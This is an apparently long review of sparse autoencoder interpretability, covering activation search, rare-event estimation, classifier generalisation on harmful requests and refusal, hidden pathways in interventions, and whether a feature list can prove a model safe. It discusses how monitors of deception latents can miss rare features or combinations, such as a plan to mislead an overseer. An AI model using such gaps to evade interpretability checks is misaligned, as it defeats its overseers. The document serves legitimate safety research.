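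One neuron in the open model Pythia-12B activated most strongly on phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". A search for prompts that strongly activate the neuron found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and to unlikely combinations such as "ie for example". The search found prompts about as fluent as the neuron's 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of text, but with activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. Less natural prompts produced even higher activations. The 500 million tokens therefore did not show the neuron's full range.

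A search can prove that an activating input exists by finding one, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on this neuron with different starting prompts, and the highest activation it found varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have badly underestimated how strongly the neuron can activate. Each run tries about 77,000 prompts, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁶ prompts of this length. When its prompts had to be reasonably fluent, the search also found slightly weaker examples for random directions in activation space than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text did.

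A run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, one run for each of 16,384 latents would take 38 days, and one for each latent in a dictionary of 34 million would take 215 years. Thompson and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoder latents, though they thought it would be worthwhile. Searching for inputs that activate these latents is harder because a ReLU latent has no gradient when it is off. The search would have to use the latent's score before the gate and, for a Top-K latent, the scores of the other latents too.

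### Why proof is expensive

Proving that a latent never fires requires an argument that covers every input. A ReLU latent with non-zero weights fires on every activation vector in some half-space, so the claim would be false if any activation vector counted as an input. It is harder to determine whether any text produces a vector in that half-space, which depends on all the earlier layers.

Once we fix which neurons in a ReLU network are on and which are off, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and it is easy to check whether the latent can fire. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed activating input is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds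 such an input, or rules one out, and stays fast as networks grow. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The problem is hard because ReLU units can do logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − a means "not a", and max(0, a + b − 1) means "a and b". A network can use such units to check m conditions on its input, with cᵢ equal to 1 if condition i holds and 0 if it doesn't. A last unit,

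max(0, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m − (m − 1)),

then fires only if all m conditions hold. Deciding whether this unit can ever fire means deciding whether any input satisfies all the conditions together, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

This result covers the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to check. Cryptographic constructions show that, under standard assumptions, someone could deliberately build a network with a hidden trigger that no efficient search would find. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a trigger by accident, because it rewards features that help on many examples.

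Researchers can avoid checking every pattern by calculating an upper limit on a latent's score instead of its exact maximum. Suppose the score is the sum of at most 0.3 from the current token, 0.4 from its position and 0.5 from the preceding text. The score then never exceeds 1.2, which proves that a latent with a threshold of 1.5 never fires. But with 30 contributions of at most 0.1 each, the limit is 3.0, and the proof fails even if the contributions never peak together and the true maximum is 0.8.

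Gross, Agrawal and colleagues explored this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved limits on the error rates of small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding how a model worked made shorter proofs possible, and a more faithful account of its workings gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern added up, much as the 30 contributions do above. This obstacle would be far more serious in a large language model, which has many more contributions to bound.

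### Reading weights instead of samples

The limits of sampling are a reason to look at a latent's weights directly. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a latent's encoder weights by the vector the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, including tokens that no sample contained, and a high score means the token tends to switch the latent on. A similar calculation with the latent's decoder direction shows which output tokens the latent promotes.

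Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Judged by output tokens, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models were semantic. This share depends on their cut-offs, which they took from the median of one layer. To check that the weights predicted real effects, they set these semantic latents to zero on the texts that activated them most. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, this changed the score of the latent's top token more than setting a similar non-semantic latent to zero did.

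The weights are a worse guide to when a latent fires. The calculation treats the activation vector as if it contained only the current token, but attention and earlier layers add information from the rest of the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in the first layers had a coherent set of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the network. A latent in a later layer could have a low score for each token on its own and still fire on a combination of tokens. Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰ ordered pairs and 10¹⁵ ordered triples.

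So reading weights can't show that a latent will stay inactive. It is more useful for choosing inputs to try, and the experiment on dead latents in Gemma shows that inputs chosen this way can activate latents that a large sample does not.

### Estimating very small probabilities

We can sometimes estimate accurately how often a latent fires even when we can't feasibly search for an input that activates it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

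Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a transformer predicts one specific token when given random strings of tokens, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. They used models with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and they chose tokens whose probability lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The methods had to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs. The same methods could in principle estimate how often a latent fires.

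One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different source in which the event is more common, then reweights each input that triggers the event by how likely it was in the original source. This works only if some of the sampled inputs trigger the event. The other approach extrapolates from activation vectors. Wu and Hilton's version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each vector into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every part with every remainder, so 65,536 vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may trigger the event even if no real input did. The estimate is accurate if the two parts vary independently, but they may not do so in real activation vectors.

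Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton's scoring rule could not handle estimates of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

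Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors and discards those furthest from triggering the event. It then copies the survivors, moves the copies at random, and repeats with a stricter cut-off. If one vector in ten survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activation vectors, so the estimate depends on how well this distribution matches the real one at its extremes.

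On average, this method came closer to the truth than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates for hexadecimal strings were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to a poor fit at the extremes. QLD scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Such a penalty is arguably right for a latent whose firing would be dangerous, so an estimator that errs on the high side would be preferable there.

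*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) examines how risk grows with the number of queries. It measures the probability that the model produces a given output for each test query by repeating the query many times. It then extends the trend in the highest of these probabilities to a number of queries too large to test.

A similar forecast for a latent could use its highest scores below the firing threshold, which a count of zero firings ignores. If a latent's highest score is 0.2 in 10,000 tokens, 0.3 in 100,000 and 0.4 in a million, it will probably cross a threshold of 0.5 at around 10 million. The forecast is reliable only if future queries resemble past ones, which the paper presents as a hope for many kinds of risk.

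Parulekar and Liu describe other work from 2026. Angell and colleagues change a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the results to estimate how often the unchanged model would give them. Wu and colleagues estimate small probabilities without sampling, but only for simple networks with random weights.

All these estimates apply to a particular source of inputs, so they may not hold for another. Wu and Hilton suggest using a source broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. This makes M finite, but possibly enormous. If some inputs are a billion times rarer under the broad source than in use, showing that a latent fires on fewer than one in a million inputs in use requires an estimate below 10⁻¹⁵ under the broad source.

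A broad source of inputs would also contain a lot of gibberish, and interference would probably activate almost any latent on some of it. Wu and Hilton foresee a similar problem in testing for catastrophic behaviour, and recommend defining a catastrophe so strictly that a model could not cause one by accident. But a single latent can easily fire by accident, so the claim that a latent never fires on any possible input is probably false for most latents.

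### Perturbing activations directly

Another option is to change the activation vectors directly instead of searching for texts. Ordinary adversarial training finds inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model on them. Latent adversarial training changes an activation vector, within a size limit, to make the model misbehave, and trains the model to behave well despite the change. Here "latent" refers to the model's internal state, not to a unit of an autoencoder. Wu and Hilton note that this can work even when a triggering input is hard to find.

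For a single ReLU latent, the smallest change that brings it to its threshold is the distance from the activation vector to the boundary, which equals the size of the negative score divided by the length of w. In the two-number example, w has length 1 and the bread recipe had a score of −0.6, so a change of more than 0.6 in the direction of w activates the deception latent. For the missed text about a deception, which had a score of −0.2, a change of more than 0.2 is enough.

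The main objection is that the changed vector, like the midpoint between two ordinary activation vectors, might be one that no text ever produces. Training the model to handle such vectors could make it somewhat worse at ordinary text without making it safer on any real input.

Defenders can reply that this is the safer mistake. If a model behaves well at every vector within a certain distance of the ordinary ones, it also behaves well at every vector in that range that real texts produce, and nobody has to know which those are. But training tests only the changes that its search finds, and this search can get stuck, as a search over prompts can. An unfamiliar text could also produce a vector outside the range. A larger range would cover more of these texts, but also more vectors that no text produces.

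## How labelled features have held up on new data

Undetermined boundaries and interference are reasons to expect some labels to fail on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't give a failure rate. Researchers have therefore tested latents on new kinds of questions, new jailbreaks, unusual images and fine-tuned models.

Most of these tests measure the accuracy of a classifier built on latents, not the accuracy of the latents' labels. If the deception latent is used to flag harmful requests, and it stays at zero on a plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions, the classifier is wrong. This isn't evidence against the label, because the request deceives nobody. Conversely, if the latent fires weakly on honest sales letters, a high cut-off will filter out these false activations, and the classifier may still get every answer right.

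### Answerable questions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a model can answer a question. The researchers used an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 and existing dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for two of its layers. They searched for the best latents with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, half of which the passage did not answer. They turned each of the best latents into a classifier by fitting a scale and a cut-off. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the full activation vectors.

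In the later of the two layers, the best latents were right on about 80 per cent of held-out SQuAD questions, and the probes on about 90 per cent. The researchers then tried both on other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, some of which contained an undefined variable. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, whose questions resemble SQuAD's. Some latents did well on questions about the age of a named person, who might or might not be a celebrity, but the probe did badly. The latents were close to chance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

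A latent could fail the celebrity test without clearly being wrong. The passage never gives the person's age, so a latent that fires when the passage lacks the answer would fire on every question in the set. These activations are correct if the label is "the passage does not contain the answer", but many are false if it is "the model cannot answer". Both labels fit the SQuAD data. Heindrich and colleagues did not test this explanation, and accuracy alone can't confirm it.

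Part of the problem was choosing the right latent. In the earlier layer, the latents selected on SQuAD did poorly on several datasets where other latents in the dictionary did much better. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on new datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent. Selecting latents on BoolQ instead made most results worse. An overseer with only familiar data would have the same difficulty, since that data would not show which latent to trust on unfamiliar inputs.

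### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test on harmful requests. They trained classifiers on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, using harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests, and turned other harmful-looking texts into harmless requests by asking only for something like a word count. The 3,850 test examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data.

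The researchers expected classifiers that use only a few latents to generalize better to new examples than linear probes, because a probe can use every number in the activation vector and so has more opportunities to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But the probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new examples. The best single latent did worse, although it came close in some cases after they retrained the dictionary on chat data. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar examples but lost more accuracy than the probe on new ones.

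The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the researchers had used latents to clean the training data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training the final classifiers. Otherwise, the probe might have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new data.

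The result does not show why the latents fell short. The model may have no single direction for harmful intent, in which case the probe could be combining many directions, or it may have one that the dictionary missed. Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions did slightly worse than probes trained on the original vectors, so the dictionary had lost some relevant information. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the latents fired on harmless requests or failed to fire on harmful ones.

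Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not have helped. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few human concepts, rather than testing sparse autoencoders themselves. He thought a fairer test would let people read the labels and decide which latents to keep or exclude. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so the gap still counts against the dictionaries. Both points seem right, since the experiment is good evidence about using latents as detectors but weak evidence about whether their labels are accurate.

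The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, but described its probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also cited other groups' negative results on probing models, steering them and removing knowledge from them, and problems such as missing features and low sensitivity.

One of those groups, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), compared latents with ordinary probes on a wide variety of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, latents rarely beat the probes, with exceptions such as when many of the training labels were wrong. Latents did better on simple datasets where a single latent was highly relevant. Probes also beat latents on shifted data, although Heindrich and colleagues describe the group's results on texts in other languages as mixed. Anthropic researchers reported more favourable results for latents in a 2024 study of classifiers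 for bioweapons questions. Latents could transfer well to other languages in some settings, but a mismatch in text format could be enough to make them worse.

*Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, a small forum study, reports a more striking failure across languages. A latent in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model predicted refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. However, the English result had a p-value of 0.014, and the latent was number 14,018 in its dictionary, which therefore has at least 14,000 latents. If the author searched them all for ones that predict refusal, about 200 could have reached that p-value by chance, so this latent may never have been a refusal feature in any language.

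### Sketches and paintings

The most favourable claim about latents on shifted data comes from research on image models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on three models that turn pictures into vectors. They then trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using either the original vectors or all the latents. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy with the original vectors, then with the latents.

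| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

In tests by Olson and colleagues, latents helped with some changes in the data and hurt with others, which is a fairer summary than their conclusion that latents improve generalisation. For DINOv2, accuracy rose on three of the four shifted datasets, but it fell on artistic images by more than the three gains combined. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for ResNet.

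These classifiers also provide little evidence about individual labels, because each classifier could use thousands of latents. Even if a "dog" latent fired on half of the cartoon cats, a classifier could still recognise the cats from other latents.

In another test, which comes closer to checking labels, Olson and colleagues compared the ImageNet classes that activate a latent with the groups in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Of 491,520 latents from DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 matched at least 99 per cent of a group, such as whales or warships. Only 6 of the same number of random directions did. This is good evidence that some latents correspond to broad concepts, but the photographs came from the same collection that the dictionaries were trained on.

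### Similar texts that a latent misses

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests more directly for missed activations. Tian, Tian and Hu collected 15 short passages that activated a latent and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new passages that activated it. GPT-4.1-mini was not given a label for the latent, so an inaccurate label could not lower the score.

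In Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million. Latents in the larger dictionaries therefore missed about one similar passage in seven. Larger dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in all seven sparse autoencoder designs the researchers compared.

Some latents with clear meanings did much worse than average. In one of the largest dictionaries, 1,347 of the latents tested scored highly for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten new passages, including 23 that fired on two or fewer. With only ten passages per latent, chance might account for some of the 82 but for very few of the 23. A latent that fires on 70 per cent of similar passages has a 15 per cent chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, but less than a 0.2 per cent chance of firing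 on two or fewer.

Low scores could also mean that the new passages were poor imitations. To check this, the researchers showed people 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with controls. People rated 79 per cent of the 62 as indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that had activated the latent. Most of the failures were therefore real missed activations.

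One known cause is feature absorption. If a dictionary has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics latent may not activate on algebra, because the penalty on activity favours using one latent instead of two, as it did with the blue squares. Similarly, the deception latent might not activate on fraudulent emails if the dictionary also had a latent for those.

Tian and colleagues tested only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on most of their examples after the examples were shortened. These requirements excluded 79 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionaries. The deception latent would usually fire often enough to be included, at about 20 times in 2 million tokens, but a latent for deceiving an overseer that fires once in 50 million tokens almost certainly would not.

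The new passages were also close imitations of familiar ones, so the scores don't show how latents respond to new kinds of text. They don't measure false activations either.

### Dictionaries and their training data

A dictionary may lack some features because they were rare in its training data. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two dictionaries on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using web text for one and conversations for the other. They then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from a few latents. Earlier work had found this direction by comparing activation vectors on harmful and harmless requests, and had shown that it controls whether a model refuses.

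The web-text dictionary had no sparse, interpretable equivalent of the refusal direction. Its most relevant latent was too broad and did not steer the model as well as the direction did. The dictionary trained on conversations did better in both respects. Smith and colleagues also found that training on the model's own conversations improved their harmful-intent classifiers, but not enough to match the probe.

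The web-text dictionary may have failed because it had no latent with the right label, rather than because such a latent didn't activate. Someone watching its latents would get no signal in either case, but the remedies differ. Adjusting the threshold might help if a latent has the right label but doesn't activate, whereas a dictionary with no latent for the concept needs different training data or a different method.

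*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features, although they differed only in their random starting weights. A latent that passes every test in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another.

### From base models to chat models

Companies usually train a base model on large amounts of text and then fine-tune it into a chat model. If dictionaries still work after fine-tuning, researchers might not have to train and label a new one for each version. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained Top-K dictionaries with 65,536 latents on the base models and applied them to the chat versions.

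The dictionaries transferred fairly well. The share of the variation in activation vectors that they failed to reproduce rose by about 5 per cent when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when the model changed too. However, a dictionary can reproduce vectors well even if its labels no longer describe what activates its latents.

Galichin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features but changes when they fire, which they call feature drift. To test this, they ran each base model and its chat version on the same web text and picked out tokens where the two activation vectors differed noticeably. These were 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active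 latents per vector, the two versions shared about 18 to 67 latents.

The overlap would be higher on ordinary tokens, because Galichin and colleagues selected tokens with unusually large changes. They also didn't check whether the labels of the newly active latents still applied.

Their main example was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and did the same for the base model. Only 5 latents were on both lists. The best combination of the chat model's 64 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's.

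Removing the combined chat direction from the model's activation vectors reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent. Removing the combined base direction reduced it only to about 70 per cent. Adding the chat direction made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests, while adding the base direction had almost no effect.

Latents already in the base model's dictionary therefore capture much of what controls refusal in the chat model. Fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the change in when they fire. The base model has no chat format, so the researchers had to take its activation vectors from a different kind of token, which may explain part of the difference. A cosine of 0.51 also means the 64 latents accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. As in Kissane and colleagues' study, a dictionary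 trained on web text captured the direction only partly.

### Counting false activations

None of these studies directly measures how often latents fire wrongly on unfamiliar text. In the two closest studies, Templeton and colleagues rated activations for four latents on familiar text, and Zhang and colleagues tested first-letter latents on isolated tokens.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would run the model on a new kind of text, such as software agent logs, collect every passage that activates a labelled latent, and have people judge whether the label fits. If they found no errors in 300 independent activations, they could be 95 per cent confident that the label is wrong for less than about 1 per cent of such activations.

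The result would also depend on how common the concept is. If the deception latent fires on every token that involves deception and on 1 in 100,000 tokens that don't, about 1 per cent of its activations are false when 1 in 1,000 tokens involves deception. That share rises to about 91 per cent when only 1 in a million does.

### Interventions and unnatural states

Interventions like those on the Golden Gate Bridge latent can put a model in a state that no text produces.

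*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent and shows that common methods produce them. Even replacing an activation vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it produces them. Suppose all natural vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. An intervention that combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the natural range.

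Some divergence is harmless because later layers don't use the part of the vector that changed. If the next layer uses only a vector's first entry, changing the second from 1 to 100 doesn't change that layer's output. Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. How a direction controls the model's output may not matter to someone who only wants to show that it can, but it should matter a great deal to someone studying how the model normally works.

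Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units that read a vector (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄):

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network classifies an input as A if the three outputs add up to more than zero and as B otherwise. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

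| Vector | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention appears to work on both B vectors, but on the first it works only because it activates u₃, which never fires on a natural vector. The result is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

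One possible check is to move the changed vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors and see whether the effect survives. For the first B vector, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a total of zero, so the network no longer outputs A. But the second changed vector moves to the same point and also fails the check, although it had activated only a unit that the network normally uses for A. The midpoint of two natural vectors may not be natural, so this check can reject sound interventions as well as misleading ones.

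An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. The changed vector still gives A when this number is low, but at 0.9 it gives C, an output the original network would not produce. Someone who tested only low values would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters to study how to detect such cases. They set each planted unit's threshold above the highest score any test prompt produced, so the units never fired on those prompts. They then changed activation vectors to make a model switch between "he" and "she" or between singular and plural verbs. Since they could turn the planted units off, they knew which successful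 switches depended on those units.

The size of the divergence was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than genuine successes, by the two distance measures used in earlier work. A small intervention is therefore not necessarily safer than a large one. When Liu and Chen used an automatic search to find directions that changed the answer, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on this task depended on planted pathways, at least for the three types that were easiest to detect.

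A better test kept every later neuron within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer. If an intervention's effect then disappears, the effect probably depended on unusual activity. The test detected most planted pathways, but it was unreliable when a pathway spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

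In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen stopped the search from using the direction it would normally find. In one version of this test, 49 of 154 successes on verbs relied on such neurons, though Liu and Chen could not confirm that these were hidden pathways. The low rate elsewhere is encouraging for standard interventions, but the same check detected at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range.

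## Can a list of a model's features show that it is safe?

The most ambitious use of labelled features is to show, from a complete list of them, that a model will never do certain things. This requires more than that most labels remain accurate on most new data.

### The hope

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features to show that the model will never manipulate people or deliberately deceive them. With such a list, researchers could make claims about every feature in the model. Those claims could rule out certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out part of the model's computation. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

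In a network without superposition, each neuron could represent one feature, so going through the neurons would give a complete list of features. Superposition prevents this, so Elhage and colleagues call any method that recovers the list a "solution to superposition".

Olah (2023) describes the same goal in *Interpretability Dreams*. Machine learning usually deals with average performance on some distribution of inputs, but a claim like "a model will never lie" covers every input, including the worst case and inputs unlike the training data. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might stand in for "all model behavior", since one can go through a list of features but not all possible inputs. He calls this idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. The task may be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures matter, but he says it is very unclear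 how to define those.

A safe model may still have deception features. Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent its unpleasant parts too, and a model couldn't follow a crime novel without some representation of lying. They suggest a subtler claim, that deception features play no part in certain circuits. For example, the deception latent might fire while a model reads a con artist's letter without influencing how the model reports its own work.

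A feature that represents harmful content can help a model refuse harmful requests. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine and estimated how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot" in its refusal. The largest contribution came from a feature that activates on text about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse, so a model without that feature might be more dangerous.

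The argument for safety then goes roughly as follows:

1. The list contains every feature the model can use on any input.
2. Each feature's label is correct on every input.
3. Any dangerous behaviour would depend on a feature or circuit that someone reading the list would recognise as dangerous.
4. Nobody finds such a feature or circuit.

If all four are true, the model is safe. Only the last can be checked by reading the list.

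### Is every feature on the list?

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. The dictionary evidently left out some of what the model had learned.

Scaling Monosemanticity also found that the more rarely a concept appeared in text, the less likely a dictionary was to have a latent for it. The paper tested this on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N live latents had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in N tokens. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were live, so it probably lacked a latent for any given concept that appeared less than about once in 12 million tokens.

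By this rule, the dictionary would almost certainly include the deception latent, which fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens. It would probably lack a latent for deceiving an overseer if that concept appeared once in 50 million tokens. Including it would take about 50 million live latents, or a total of more than 140 million if 65 per cent were dead, as in the largest dictionary. The rule comes from concepts with one-word names and may not hold for more abstract ones. Researchers could also add text about the concept to the dictionary's training data, as they did with conversations for the refusal direction. But they would first have to think of the concept, which a complete list was supposed to make unnecessary.

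Reconstruction error is another sign that the list is incomplete. The dictionaries' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in Claude's activation vectors, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. This remainder may include features as well as noise.

Reducing the error would help, but a low average error can't show that a rare feature is on the list. Suppose a feature fires on 1 in 50 million tokens and accounts for a tenth of the variation on those tokens. It then accounts for about 2 billionths of the total variation. A dictionary that captured 99.9999 per cent of the total could still leave the feature out.

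Templeton and colleagues say they have no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but they think it quite likely that they have found orders of magnitude too few. They studied only one layer, and they expect that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did. They also suspect that some features are spread across several layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of each one.

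It isn't clear that a model has a definite number of features, and a longer list is not always closer to complete. The smallest of the three dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. In the extreme, a dictionary could give every sampled activation vector its own latent, which would reconstruct the sample perfectly but explain nothing about any other vector.

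The argument also requires a list of every feature the model *can* use, not just those it used on the sample. Suppose a model has a feature that is active only when it can copy itself to another computer. If no sampled text puts the model in that position, the dictionary can't learn the feature. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, for the same reason that it can't show that a silent latent is dead.

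### Is every label right?

Badly placed boundaries and interference most directly affect the requirement that each label hold on every input. This requirement is almost certainly not met, because nearly any latent will probably activate on some strange input. A more reasonable requirement is that no latent with a harmless label does something dangerous.

Even if 99.99 per cent of the labels in a list of 12 million features are accurate enough, 1,200 are not, and one of those could be for the feature that matters for safety. The 99.99 per cent figure is a guess, because nobody has measured the error rate on unfamiliar text. It is probably too high, since many of the features are rare.

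Checking 12 million labels at one minute each would also take one person about 100 working years. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as neurons that each detect one word in one language, so that people can understand a family without examining every member. This would help less with safety than with understanding the model in general, because the safety concern is the one member that doesn't behave like the rest.

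Researchers could also have AI systems write and check the labels, as they already do on a smaller scale. Olah thinks this could be important but worries about relying on one AI to audit another. He thinks ways around this problem might make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

Studying circuits means checking the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Two layers with 12 million live latents each have about 144 trillion possible connections between them. Researchers can estimate which connections matter on a given prompt, but a connection that has no effect on the tested prompts might affect others, like the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe. To establish that the deception latent plays no part in how a model reports its work, someone has to show this for every report the model might write.

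### Would danger look like a feature?

A model might be dangerous even if a complete, perfectly labeled list of its features contained nothing alarming. Some interpretability researchers, including people who work on sparse autoencoders, doubt that everything a model does has to pass through features that people can name.

A feature's meaning can depend on how the rest of the network uses it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model has a similar internal variable, the passages that activate it most may have no visible theme, or a misleading one. Only someone who understands the surrounding computation could say what the variable does. A feature can also play different roles in different circuits, so a label that fits its strongest examples could be wrong about its role in the circuit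 that matters.

A model can also represent something with a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to pick out New York City when combined. Similarly, a plan to mislead an overseer might be a combination of features for "the person checking this work", "what that person expects to see" and "the test failed". An honest report of a failed test might also use all three. There are far too many such combinations to list and label.

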